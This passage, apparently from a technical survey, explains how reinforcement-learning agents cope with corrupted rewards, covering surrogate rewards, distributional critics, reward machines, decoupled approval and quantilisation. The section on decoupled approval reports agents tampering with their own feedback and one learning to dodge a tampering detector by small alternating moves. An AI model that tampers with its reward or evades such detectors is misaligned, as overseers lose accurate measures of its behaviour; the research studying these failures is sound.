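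Errors can also teach an agent to end a task early. Wang and colleagues tested this with CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, for up to 200 steps. They randomly changed some rewards to −1. With 30% of rewards changed, the average per step is still positive, at 0.4, and a deep Q-network trained on the uncorrected rewards scored 173. With 70% changed, the average is −0.4, so the network earns most by letting the pole fall at once. It scored 17 when trained on these rewards and 186 when trained on surrogate rewards.

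When a reward has more than two levels, random errors can reverse the ranking of outcomes even if all attempts are equally long. The three-level detector gives an average reward of 0.725 for a half-open drawer and 0.70 for a fully open one, so the robot would learn to stop halfway. A similar problem arises when a robot's reward combines two detectors, because a sensor that misses half of all collisions halves the average collision penalty but leaves the reward for speed unchanged.

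The error rates may also depend on what the robot does. Suppose one grip opens the drawer in 90% of attempts but puts the arm in front of the camera, so the detector misses 40% of its successes. A second grip works in only 70% of attempts, but the detector misses only 10% of its successes. With no false alarms, the average reward is 0.54 for the first grip and 0.63 for the second. Correcting both with the average miss rate of 25% raises these to 0.72 and 0.84, so the robot still prefers the worse grip. The correction would need a separate error matrix for each grip.

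### Estimating the error rates

Engineers rarely know the confusion matrix in advance. Wang and colleagues estimate it during training from repeated readings. The program stores the observed rewards for each combination of state and action, and treats the most frequent value as the true one. If a particular pull has earned 1 eight times and 0 twice, the program treats 1 as the true reward and counts the two 0s as detector misses. It adds up these disagreements over all combinations to estimate the matrix, and keeps updating it. In a small test problem, the researchers changed the error rates three times over 70,000 steps, and the method adapted because it stored only recent readings.

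The vote gives wrong results when the true reward varies, as it does with the sticking runner. The program would treat the runner's 20 failures in 100 as detector errors. It would also treat a pull that worked in 40 of 100 attempts as one that always fails, and count the 40 successes as false alarms.

The procedure also needs states to recur, but a robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state. Wang and colleagues addressed this by grouping similar states, dividing those of CartPole into 80 cells and treating neighbouring frames in Atari games as one state.

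### How well surrogate rewards work

In the Atari tests, PPO agents learned five games while the researchers swapped rewards of 0 and 1 at random. With estimated error rates, Wang and colleagues report average improvements over uncorrected rewards of 84.6% at a 10% error rate and 80.8% at 30%. The scores show where the gains came from:

| Game | 10% error, uncorrected | 10% error, corrected | 30% error, uncorrected | 30% error, corrected |
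|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,835 | 2,844 | 538 | 1,543 |
| Carnival | 1,239 | 5,515 | 920 | 4,094 |
| Phoenix | 4,609 | 5,669 | 2,600 | 2,589 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,709 | 2,295 | 1,110 | 1,591 |
| Seaquest | 849 | 2,334 | 409 | 262 |

The percentages compare the sums of the five scores, so games with large gains in points affect them most. Without Carnival, the improvement at 30% error falls from 81% to 29%. At that error rate, the score did not improve on Phoenix and fell on Seaquest. Each score is an average of only three training runs. For the lower error rate, the printed scores give an improvement of 82%, not 84.6%.

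The correction mattered partly because Atari games can end early. At a 30% error rate, a step that scores no points still earns an average reward of 0.3, and a step that scores earns 0.7. An agent can therefore collect more observed reward by prolonging the game than by scoring.

At 70% error, the researchers report a gain of 757% with known error rates. This is plausible because, at that level of error, the uncorrected rewards favour steps that score nothing. They also report a gain of 649% with estimated error rates, which is harder to understand. A plain majority vote can't produce that result, because the most frequent reading is wrong at 70% error.

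Chen and colleagues later tested surrogate rewards on a longer version of CartPole, with 50 training runs per setting. At a 10% error rate, a deep Q-network averaged 394 with uncorrected rewards and 340 with surrogates based on estimated error rates. At 30%, the averages were 278 and 324. Neither difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. This fits the arithmetic above, since at these error rates each step still earns a positive reward on average and the best policy hasn't changed.

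### Replacing the average with the most common value

The *distributional reward critic*, which Chen and colleagues developed, handles continuous states by training a neural network to predict the whole distribution of observed rewards. It divides the reward range into bins of equal width. For each state and action, the network outputs a probability for every bin, and it learns these from the bins in which the observed rewards fell. The program then moves each observed reward from its own bin to the most probable one:

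$$\hat r = \tilde r + \ell\,(\hat y - \tilde y)$$

Here r̃ is the observed reward, ỹ is the number of its bin, ŷ is the number of the most probable bin and ℓ is the bin width. If the bins are 1 wide, the observed reward is 5.3 in bin 5, and bin 2 is the most probable, the robot receives 2.3. The calculation keeps the reward's position within its bin, so it can recover the true reward exactly if errors shift rewards by whole bins, as Chen and colleagues assume.

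The three-level drawer shows why this can work where averaging fails. Romoff and colleagues' reward estimator would learn the average rewards, 0.725 for half open and 0.70 for fully open. The critic would learn that the most common reading is "half open" when the drawer is half open (55%) and "fully open" when it is fully open (70%), and it would give rewards of 0.5 and 1.

Classifiers normally train by minimising *cross-entropy*, which penalises a network for giving a low probability to the value that occurred. Chen and colleagues use an ordinal version, which multiplies the penalty for each reading by

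$$1 + \frac{|\hat y - \tilde y|}{n-1}$$

where n is the number of bins. A reading in the predicted bin counts once, and a reading at the opposite end of the range counts twice. This helps when good rewards are rare. Early in training, nearly all of a clumsy robot's rewards fall in one or two low bins, and an ordinary classifier can do well by ignoring the others. In the simulated half-cheetah task, the ordinal version raised the average return from 852 to 2,127.

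The recovery is exact only if the bins line up with the steps by which the errors shift the reward, so the number of bins matters. When an engineer doesn't know the right number, the program trains several networks with different numbers of bins. Adding bins makes the prediction harder, so the cross-entropy rises, but in theory the ordinary cross-entropy stops rising at the right number. In experiments, the ordinal cross-entropy levels off near the same number. After each round of training, the program adds a vote for the number just before the ordinal cross-entropy begins to climb faster again. It then uses the network with the most votes, giving recent votes more weight.

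It also has to estimate the reward range, which it does using the 1st and 99th percentiles of the observed rewards from the last 20 rounds. Keeping all past rewards instead cut the half-cheetah's return from 2,698 to 1,668, even without any reward errors, because thousands of poor early rewards kept the estimated maximum low.

Chen and colleagues tested the critic with PPO on the same four simulated robots that Romoff and colleagues had used. They divided the rewards into 6, 10 or 16 bins and moved 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of them to other bins at random, which gives 48 settings with 50 training runs each. The critic came first, or within 5% of first, in 44 of the 48. The best of the older methods, the reward estimator, managed 11. This version of the critic knew the bins in advance. The version that chose its own bins also reached 44, in a comparison with only the methods that need no prior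 information. The table gives the returns with 10 bins and half the rewards moved:

| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker | Reaching arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no reward errors | 2,123 | 2,621 | 2,222 | −4.9 |
| PPO | 2,188 | 948 | 1,464 | −42.4 |
| Reward estimator | 2,104 | 1,166 | 1,727 | −77.8 |
| Surrogate rewards, true matrix known | 2,632 | 763 | 884 | −19.0 |
| Critic, bins known | 2,687 | 2,279 | 2,238 | −5.4 |
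| Critic, bins chosen by the program | 2,664 | 2,259 | 2,170 | −20.5 |

On two of the robots, surrogate rewards did worse than no correction, even though the method was given the true confusion matrix. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because a surrogate reward depends only on the current reading, while the critic pools readings from similar states, which also removes noise. They also left the surrogate method's scaling setting at 1 on these tasks because tuning it requires the true rewards.

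The researchers generated the errors from the model the critic assumes, which gives it an advantage. That advantage disappears with Gaussian and uniform noise, but the critic still came first or close to it in 10 of 12 comparisons, while the reward estimator did so in 7. Ordinary PPO also coped well with Gaussian noise. It averaged 2,736 on the half-cheetah with noise at least two and a half times as strong as that which made PPO fail in Romoff and colleagues' experiment. Chen and colleagues trained for twice as long and used different PPO software, so the benefit of a correction evidently depends a good deal on the learner it is added to.

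The critic's main assumption is that the most common observed value in every situation is the true one. The error rates can be unknown and can differ between situations. In the two-grip example, misses of 40% and 10% would both be harmless, provided the network can determine from the robot's state whether the drawer opened. But if the arm blocked the camera in 60% of successes, the critic would also change the rewards for the other 40% to zero, and the robot would do better with the uncorrected rewards. The assumption can also fail when errors are spread unevenly over a few bins. With six bins and 70% of rewards moved, a wrong bin can collect more than the 30% left in the right one. In that setting, the half-cheetah's return was −3 with the bins known and 540 with the bins chosen by the program.

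### Tasks with several stages

Detector errors cause a different problem when the reward depends on earlier events. Suppose the robot must open a drawer, take out a cup and close the drawer again. The drawer is closed in both the first and last pictures, so the robot needs a record of its progress. A *reward machine* provides this record as a diagram of stages, with an event that leads from each stage to the next and a reward for reaching the end. If the detector wrongly reports that the robot has taken the cup, the machine moves to the next stage, and the robot earns its reward for closing the drawer with the cup still inside.

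*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* presents a method, Prob-IRM, that learns the machine itself from unreliable event detectors. It starts by working out how far to trust each detection. In one example, a robot moves around an office plan of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine, and its coffee detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.99. When the detector fires, the probability that the robot is really at a coffee machine is

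$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65$$

Even with a detector this good, about a third of its detections are false, because most squares have no coffee machine. Prob-IRM therefore keeps a probability for every stage of the reward machine, here 0.65 for "has coffee" and 0.35 for "still needs coffee", instead of moving straight to the next stage. The policy takes these probabilities as input. The robot's reward at each step is the increase in the probability that it has finished the task, minus the increase in the probability that it has failed beyond recovery.

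To learn the stages, the program draws ten possible sequences of events from each attempt's uncertain record. A logic-based learner then looks for a simple machine that explains most of them. The learner is penalized only slightly for leaving a rare sequence unexplained, so it can disregard many detector errors. The program learns a new machine when the current one's predictions about which attempts succeeded are wrong too often. This requires knowing for certain whether each attempt succeeded, perhaps because a person checks. The method therefore handles detector errors about the intermediate steps, but not about the final result.

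The researchers tested three office tasks, such as fetching coffee and taking it to an office, and three in which a simulated ball had to touch coloured balls in a given order. They set the detectors so that a reported event was real 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. In the main tests, only the detectors for the first required event made errors. Prob-IRM solved all six tasks and usually performed about as well as a policy given a correct, hand-written reward machine. It did poorly only when it had to visit four places in order with detectors set to 80%. An earlier method that trusted every detection did well on most tasks with perfect detectors but much worse with noisy ones. A version of PPO with a memory network instead of a reward machine solved none of the office tasks.

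When all the relevant detectors in the coffee task made errors, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. The hand-written machine let the robot go straight from start to finish if coffee and office were detected together, so small probabilities of false detections added up with every step and ended attempts too soon. These probabilities added up more slowly in the learned machine.

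Longer tasks are harder because fewer successful attempts are recorded without errors. If each event had an 80% chance of being recorded correctly, only a third of five-event sequences would be entirely correct. At 80% reliability, performance began to fall when the robot had to visit four places and collapsed at five. The search for a machine also took longer, and in the worst case used 75% of the total computing time. In another test on the coffee task, the researchers replaced the simulated detectors with trained classifiers, whose errors varied from event to event. Neither the learned machine nor the hand-written one then led to a good policy.

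Prob-IRM also treats every detection as independent evidence. If the robot stays on one square for three steps and the coffee detector fires each time, the probability that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. The last figure is the chance that at least one of three independent detections was real, 1 − 0.35³. But the robot hasn't moved, so the coffee machine was there for either all three steps or none of them. The researchers found that this made little difference in their tests, where the detectors' errors were random. If something else on the square sets off the detector every time, the robot's estimate that it has coffee keeps rising while it stays there, even though it has none.

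## Errors that recur in the same situations

Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and always reads 1 there, although the true reward is 0. None of the corrections described so far would help. After a thousand visits, the mean, median and most common reading are all 1. A confusion matrix for the shower would solve the problem, but to estimate one, the robot would have to compare its readings there with the true reward, which it never receives.

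Methods designed for random corruption also fail when errors recur in the same situations. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary replace rewards with any values, but only for randomly selected readings. The robot therefore still collects clean readings in every state, and a robust average can recover the true reward if they outnumber the corrupt ones. It cannot do so in the shower, where every reading is corrupt.

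### A decision process with two rewards

To study this problem, Everitt and colleagues define the *corrupt-reward Markov decision process*. It is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and actions, in which each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1 and its own corruption function C_s:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

In the kitchen, where the sensor works, the function leaves every number unchanged. In the shower, it turns every number into 1. Neither function changes over time, so every visit to a state gives the same reading.

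The robot is told only that its process belongs to some class, such as "any house in which at most one room corrupts the reward". Worst-case regret here means the largest regret over that class.

### Why no method can handle every kind of corruption

If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, no learning method is guaranteed to do well. Everitt and colleagues prove that every method's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Their proof pairs each world with another in which the true rewards are reversed but the observed rewards are the same.

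A house with two rooms is enough to see how this works. The sensor reads 0.3 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. In one world, the kitchen reading is right and the true reward in the shower is 0. To get the mirror world, subtract each true reward from 1:

| | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| Reading in both worlds | 0.3 | 1 |
| True reward in the first world | 0.3 | 0 |
| True reward in the mirror world | 0.7 | 1 |

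In the mirror world, the sensor works in the shower but is wrong in the kitchen, where it reports a true reward of 0.7 as 0.3. The robot can't rule this out, because any corruption function is possible.

The rest of the proof is arithmetic:

1. The robot gets the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves in the same way in both.
2. The two true rewards for each room add up to 1. If the robot earns a total of G over t steps in the first world, it earns t − G in the mirror world.
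3. Let M be the highest total that any policy can earn in the first world and m the lowest. The policy that earns m there is the best one in the mirror world, where it earns t − m.
4. The robot's regret is M − G in the first world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the first world. Applying the argument to the world where this gap is largest gives the theorem:

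$$\text{worst-case regret of any method} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\times\,\text{worst-case regret of the worst policy}$$

In the two-room house, a robot that stays in the shower loses 0.3 per step in the first world and nothing in the mirror world. The reverse is true for a robot that stays in the kitchen. A robot that chooses between the rooms by coin toss loses an average of 0.15 per step in either world, half the maximum.

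With more rooms, the result can be much worse than half. Suppose the sensor reads the same in all ten rooms of a house and only one room has any true reward. Whatever the robot does, it spends at most a tenth of its time in the room it visits least. If that room has the reward, the robot loses at least 0.9 per step.

Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because if every corruption function is possible, the readings have no connection with the true reward. They take the theorem as a reason to state exactly how the two are related, and they assume that only a few states are corrupt. They reject another natural assumption, that the reading is never off by more than some small amount, because the shower reading is off by the full range of the scale.

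### When only a few states are corrupt

The assumption is that at most q of the risky states are corrupt. A state is risky unless the designers have made it safe, for example by checking the reward equipment in their own laboratory.

It seems that a robot could cope with recurring reward errors by treating the observed reward as evidence about the true reward instead of maximising it. Such a robot starts with a probability for every possible world, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and chooses the actions with the highest expected true reward.

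Everitt and colleagues prove that this robot can still do almost as badly as possible, even if it can go straight to any room and stay there, and even if most rooms have a decent true reward. Suppose ten rooms give readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. After visiting them all, the robot settles in the room that its beliefs favour, which is probably the one that reads 1.0. But the same readings would occur in a house where that room is the shower, with a true reward of 0.1, and the room that reads 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only two readings are wrong in that house. The robot stays in the shower and earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1. With n risky states, the loss per step can reach

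$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

Having the robot avoid suspiciously high scores doesn't help. If it rejects perfect scores and chooses the room that scores 0.9, there is another possible house where that room is the bad one.

This result concerns only the worst case. If the robot's initial probabilities match how often sensors really fail in each kind of room, it will earn the most true reward possible on average, although it will do badly in some houses. Those probabilities are hard to get because the robot can't check them against its own readings.

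### Feedback from another room

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so all its evidence about the shower comes through a wet sensor. Everitt and colleagues first propose *decoupled feedback*, where the robot can receive information about one state while it is in another. They write R̂_s(s′) for what the robot learns about state s′ while in state s, which may be nothing.

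Their simplest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt:

| | Received in state 1 | Received in state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | state 1 earns 0 | state 2 earns 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled feedback | state 1 earns 0, state 2 earns 1 | state 1 earns 0, state 2 earns 1 | (0, 1) |

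With ordinary feedback, either reading could be wrong, so the robot can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both to be wrong. With decoupled feedback, both places report the same pair of rewards. That pair must be correct, because otherwise both places would be corrupt, and the robot knows that at most one is.

The general condition is similar. The robot can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that state from

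- at least one safe state, or
- more than 2q states, when at most q states are corrupt.

In the second case, the robot takes a majority vote. If two states may be corrupt, it needs reports from five, because the three correct reports will agree and outnumber the other two.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a robot moving at random will collect all the reports it needs in a finite time, but their upper bound on that time is loose. For an open grid of 25 tiles and five actions, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, although several thousand would probably be enough.

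Human evaluation can easily meet the condition, because the robot can ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful, or the designers can review its behaviour back in the laboratory. But the theorem covers only errors that depend on where the robot is when it receives the report. If the person wrongly believes that robots should stand in showers, the robot will hear the same wrong answer in every room, and a majority vote will confirm it.

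A robot that learns from demonstrations may be unable to correct recurring errors. It infers the reward from a person's actions and learns mainly about states within a few steps of where the person is acting, so it may have too few viewpoints to correct errors by vote. Everitt and colleagues construct a case with two rooms. In the second room, the robot always sees the person trying to stay there. Either the person prefers that room, or the robot is misreading an attempt to leave. Under either explanation, the person would end up in the other room half the time, and nothing the person does in the first room helps the robot tell which explanation is right. If the robot is misreading the person but considers that explanation less likely, it will stay in the wrong room forever.

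With three redundant sensors, two working ones can outvote a faulty third, but only if the sensors fail for different reasons. Three copies of an image classifier trained on the same pictures will probably all accept the same wrong drawer, so they should be counted as one sensor. A camera and a sensor in the drawer handle are less likely to fail together.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a later method in which a program generates examples of possible behaviour and has a person label them with rewards. The program trains a reward model on these labels before deploying an agent to maximise the learned reward. The person can therefore judge the shower example before a robot acts it out, but only if the program generates it.

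*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies a related situation, in which the robot sees its reward only through a monitor that sometimes hides it. For example, if a human supervisor leaves the room, the rewards stop arriving although the task hasn't changed. A hidden reward is easier to deal with than a false one because the robot knows the reward is missing.

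### Scoring an action the robot did not take

Everitt's group also helped to develop a version of decoupled feedback that works with neural networks. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) replaces the reward with *approval*, a supervisor's score for how good an action is in the long run. Because the score accounts for later consequences, the agent only has to learn to choose the action with the highest score. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other.

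Suppose a house robot can clean the counter (a score of 1), do nothing (0) or press a button that adds 10 to the next score it receives (−1, because the supervisor disapproves). If the supervisor scores the action the robot takes, pressing the button gets −1 + 10 = 9, so the robot learns to press it. If the supervisor instead scores a separately chosen action, pressing the button adds 10 to that action's score, whichever action it is. If the robot presses the button in a share p of steps, the average scores are 1 + 10p for cleaning, 10p for doing nothing and −1 + 10p for pressing the button, so cleaning still scores highest.

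In a policy-gradient method, the extra amount c drops out of the average update entirely:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big]}_{=\,0}$$

Here k is the action that the supervisor scores and δ(k) is the uncorrupted score. The two factors in the last term separate only because the agent chose k independently of the action it took. The final factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add to 1.

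Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulator stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push the blocks. The table gives the share of episodes in which the feedback changed substantially and the average true return:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning from rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
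| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, approval of a separate action | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learning from true rewards that it cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The best decoupled agent tampered no more often than an agent that gained nothing by moving the blocks, which still moved them in 6% of episodes. The detector caught nearly all tampering by an agent that had trained without it, but an agent that trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and often escaped detection.

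Approval alone produced most of the improvement in return. Adding decoupling raised the policy-gradient agent's return by only 0.3, although it cut tampering by two-thirds. The approval scores were unusually good because they came from a network trained on the true rewards. A real supervisor would have to judge actions without seeing their results, which is hard for small motor commands but easier for instructions such as "go to the kitchen". Training took about 100 million steps, and most results are averages over two runs.

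The proof assumes that tampering changes all scores by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises only its own scores, for example if the robot stages its work in a way that leads the supervisor to approve of staging.

### A random choice among good states

Decoupled feedback needs a second source of information, but many robots have only the reward. For these robots, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The robot visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. The house robot would find many high-reward states besides standing in the shower, so it would probably pick one of those instead.

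The bound on its regret follows from how many good and corrupt states there are. Let x be the share of all states that are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common, so that at least a share 1 − δ of states have a true reward of δ or more. The chance of picking a corrupt state from the list is then at most x/(1 − δ). In the worst case a corrupt state earns nothing and every other state on the list earns only δ, so the average true reward per step is at least

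$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{x}{1-\delta}\right)$$

A low threshold accepts poor states, while a high one leaves a short list on which the corrupt states make up a larger share. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √x. Putting this into the formula gives a true reward of at least (1 − √x)², and since no state earns more than 1,

$$\text{regret per step} \;\le\; 1 - (1 - \sqrt{x})^2$$

If 1 state in 1,000 is corrupt, the threshold is 0.968. At least 3.2% of states, or about 32, have a true reward that high, so the robot picks the corrupt state at most about once in 32 tries. Its regret is at most 1 − 0.968², or about 0.06. This limit rises to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10% are.

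Choosing at random helps because a robot that maximises its observed reward is drawn to states where an error has inflated the reading. If errors were equally likely everywhere, choosing at random would gain nothing.

The agent also has to choose randomly among states, not actions. Many learning algorithms already choose some actions at random, either a fixed share of the time (ε-greedy) or with probabilities that rise with the estimated value (softmax). But if one of a hundred actions leads to a good state and the other 99 lead to the shower, a random action almost always ends in the shower, while a random choice between the two states avoids it half the time.

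### The gridworld test

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four of them were goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and all the others earned 0.1. Each agent took a million steps in each of 100 runs. The table shows the average true reward per step, with the standard deviation across runs for the quantilising agents:

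| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.38 ± 0.35 | 0.13 ± 0.27 | 0.05 ± 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.59 ± 0.43 | 0.62 ± 0.42 | 0.50 ± 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.74 ± 0.35 | 0.67 ± 0.39 | 0.77 ± 0.32 |

Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed on it in every setting. Its observed reward was about 0.92 per step, so it would have seemed to be doing very well to anyone who watched only that number. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agents had almost the same observed reward as Q-learning but about 80 times as much true reward.

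The standard deviations are large because of how the method works. With four goal tiles and δ = 0.2, the average would be 0.74 if 82% of runs ended on a goal tile and the rest on the corrupt one. That split would also produce a standard deviation of 0.35, which matches the table. The average therefore doesn't describe a typical robot, since about four in five do nearly as well as possible and the fifth stays on the corrupt tile permanently.

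The results with one goal tile are worse than the theory suggests. With δ = 0.8, only the goal tile and the corrupt tile pass the threshold, and an even choice between them would earn about 0.45. The agent earned 0.05, so it ended up on the corrupt tile in roughly 19 runs out of 20. Everitt and colleagues don't explain this.

### What the bound assumes

With one corrupt tile in 25, the formula guarantees a true reward of at least 0.64, but the guarantee doesn't apply to this grid because it requires at least five tiles with a true reward of 0.8 or more. The risk depends on the ratio of good states to corrupt ones, and robot tasks often have few good states. Suppose a drawer robot can reach 1,000 positions. The middle drawer is fully open in three of them, and the detector wrongly reports it as fully open in one other. Only 0.1% of states are corrupt, but the robot chooses at random among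 the four with an observed reward of 1, so it picks the corrupt one a quarter of the time.

The bound also requires that the robot can stay in a good state and keep collecting reward there. A cleaning robot has to move around to collect reward, so it must choose among policies instead of states. Picking at random from the policies with the highest observed reward doesn't work, because hundreds of them may be different routes to the same shower. Everitt and colleagues' general version therefore picks among policies that collect their reward in different states, and favours those that collect it in many states.

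This version could not run on a real robot because it has to estimate the value of every policy. Even a grid of 25 tiles with five actions has 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, ways to assign one action to each tile. If the robot spends much of its time travelling between rewarding states, the threshold must also be close to 0, which makes the guarantee weak. Everitt and colleagues present the general version as a theoretical definition and leave a practical one to future work. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, likewise describes quantilisation as more a theoretical tool than a design that someone could build.

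Both remedies assume a finite number of states, all of which the robot can visit. A real robot arm has continuous joint angles, so it has to generalise from the positions it has tried to those it hasn't.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Later researchers made the idea more practical by starting from behaviour that people already trust. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, ranks human demonstrations by their observed reward and trains a policy to imitate only the best ones. A policy that perfectly imitates the top tenth repeats any given behaviour at most ten times as often as the demonstrators did. If the demonstrators lost an average of 0.01 per attempt to harms that the reward leaves out, the policy loses an average of at most 0.1.

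This guarantee holds if the reward never understates how good a behaviour is. If the reward can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only a policy that imitates all the demonstrations has a guarantee. Carey tested the method on three tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned a reward for leaning forward, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to lean until it fell over. Quantilising policies earned more true reward than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the robot task, and only when they imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two tasks, one of which was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied.

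*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two objections to methods of this kind. Someone has to supply the trusted behaviour and decide how selective to be. Being more selective seems to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until the system suddenly fails.

A more recent approach lets the robot learn by reinforcement but penalises it for going to unfamiliar places. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a *base policy* whose behaviour is acceptable. They assume that the observed and true rewards have a correlation of r in the situations that this policy visits, and they make no assumption about other situations. They then prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves the true reward:

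$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{observed improvement} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Both improvements are in standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how much the time the new policy spends in each state differs from the base policy's. If r is 0.8, the observed improvement is 0.9 and χ² is 1, the true reward has improved by at least 0.375. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen. If the base policy spends 1% of its time in the shower and the new policy spends all its time there, χ² is 99.

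One of their tests closely resembles the shower example. A robot on a grid has to water tomatoes, but if it stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Ordinary training on the observed reward ended with a true reward of 2.35, below the base policy's 5.86. With the penalty on unfamiliar states, the robot reached 9.17. Penalising unfamiliar actions instead gave only 6.24, because a few small changes in what a robot does can take it to entirely new states.

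These figures are medians of five runs with the best of several penalty strengths, and finding the best strength requires knowing the true reward. The theory gives a formula for it, but the formula depends on r, which designers would have to estimate by checking a sample of the base policy's behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend the method to train against the worst true reward that fits the correlation. They point out that this reward can be arbitrarily bad in states the base policy never visits. A base policy that never enters the bathroom therefore provides no evidence about the shower, and both guarantees cover only policies that also stay out of the bathroom.

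### Looking for sudden jumps

Another way to find corrupt states is to compare each reading with those nearby. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states, while corruption produces abrupt spikes. For example, the true reward might rise by 0.1 per tile along a corridor of five tiles. If the readings are 0.2, 0.3, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.6, the third must be wrong, because it differs from its neighbours by 0.7 and 0.5. The robot can ignore that tile and learn from the others with any common algorithm. In two simple gridworlds, the method found the corrupt states and learned the best policy.

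The method only works if the designers supply a measure of distance between states and the robot knows which state it is in. But water that damages a reward sensor may also damage a position sensor. Everitt and colleagues left the problem of corrupt state information open in 2017. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) gives the first guarantee for Q-learning when an adversary can corrupt both the reward and the robot's observation of its next state.

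Gradual errors are harder to detect this way. If steam affects the sensor a little in the hall, more at the bathroom door and most in the shower, the readings rise smoothly, without a spike. A robot's first success can also look like an error, as it can with truncated rewards, because a yes-or-no reward jumps from 0 to 1 in a single movement.

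## Reward models learned from faulty human labels

A detector can tell whether a drawer is open, but few people could write a rule that scores a robot's backflip. Watching two short clips and choosing the better one is much easier. *Preference-based* reinforcement learning trains a neural network on many such choices. This network, called a *reward model*, scores behaviour and supplies the observed reward. People sometimes choose the wrong clip, and their mistakes cause errors in the reward.

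### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing clip A over clip B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

R(A) is the sum of the reward model's outputs over all the steps in clip A. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. The loss for each comparison is

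$$-\ln P(\text{chosen clip} \succ \text{other clip})$$

and the program adjusts the network to make the average loss as small as possible.

Suppose people compare a smooth pull on the drawer with a jerky one 20 times, and choose the smooth pull 19 times. The loss is lowest when the model predicts a 95% chance of choosing the smooth pull, which requires a score gap of ln 19, or 2.94. If one of those 19 choices had gone to the jerky pull because someone pressed the wrong button, the count would be 18 to 2 and the gap would fall to ln 9, or 2.20.

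A single wrong label can have a large effect because the labels that the model rates as unlikely change it the most. Each label moves the gap between the two clips' scores in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to that choice. If the model gives the smooth pull a 95% chance of being preferred, a label for the smooth pull counts 0.05 and a label for the jerky one counts 0.95, so one wrong label cancels 19 correct ones. In practice, people rarely compare the same two clips twice, but the network generalises between clips, so a wrong label also shifts the scores of others that look similar.

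### Slips, biases and difficult comparisons

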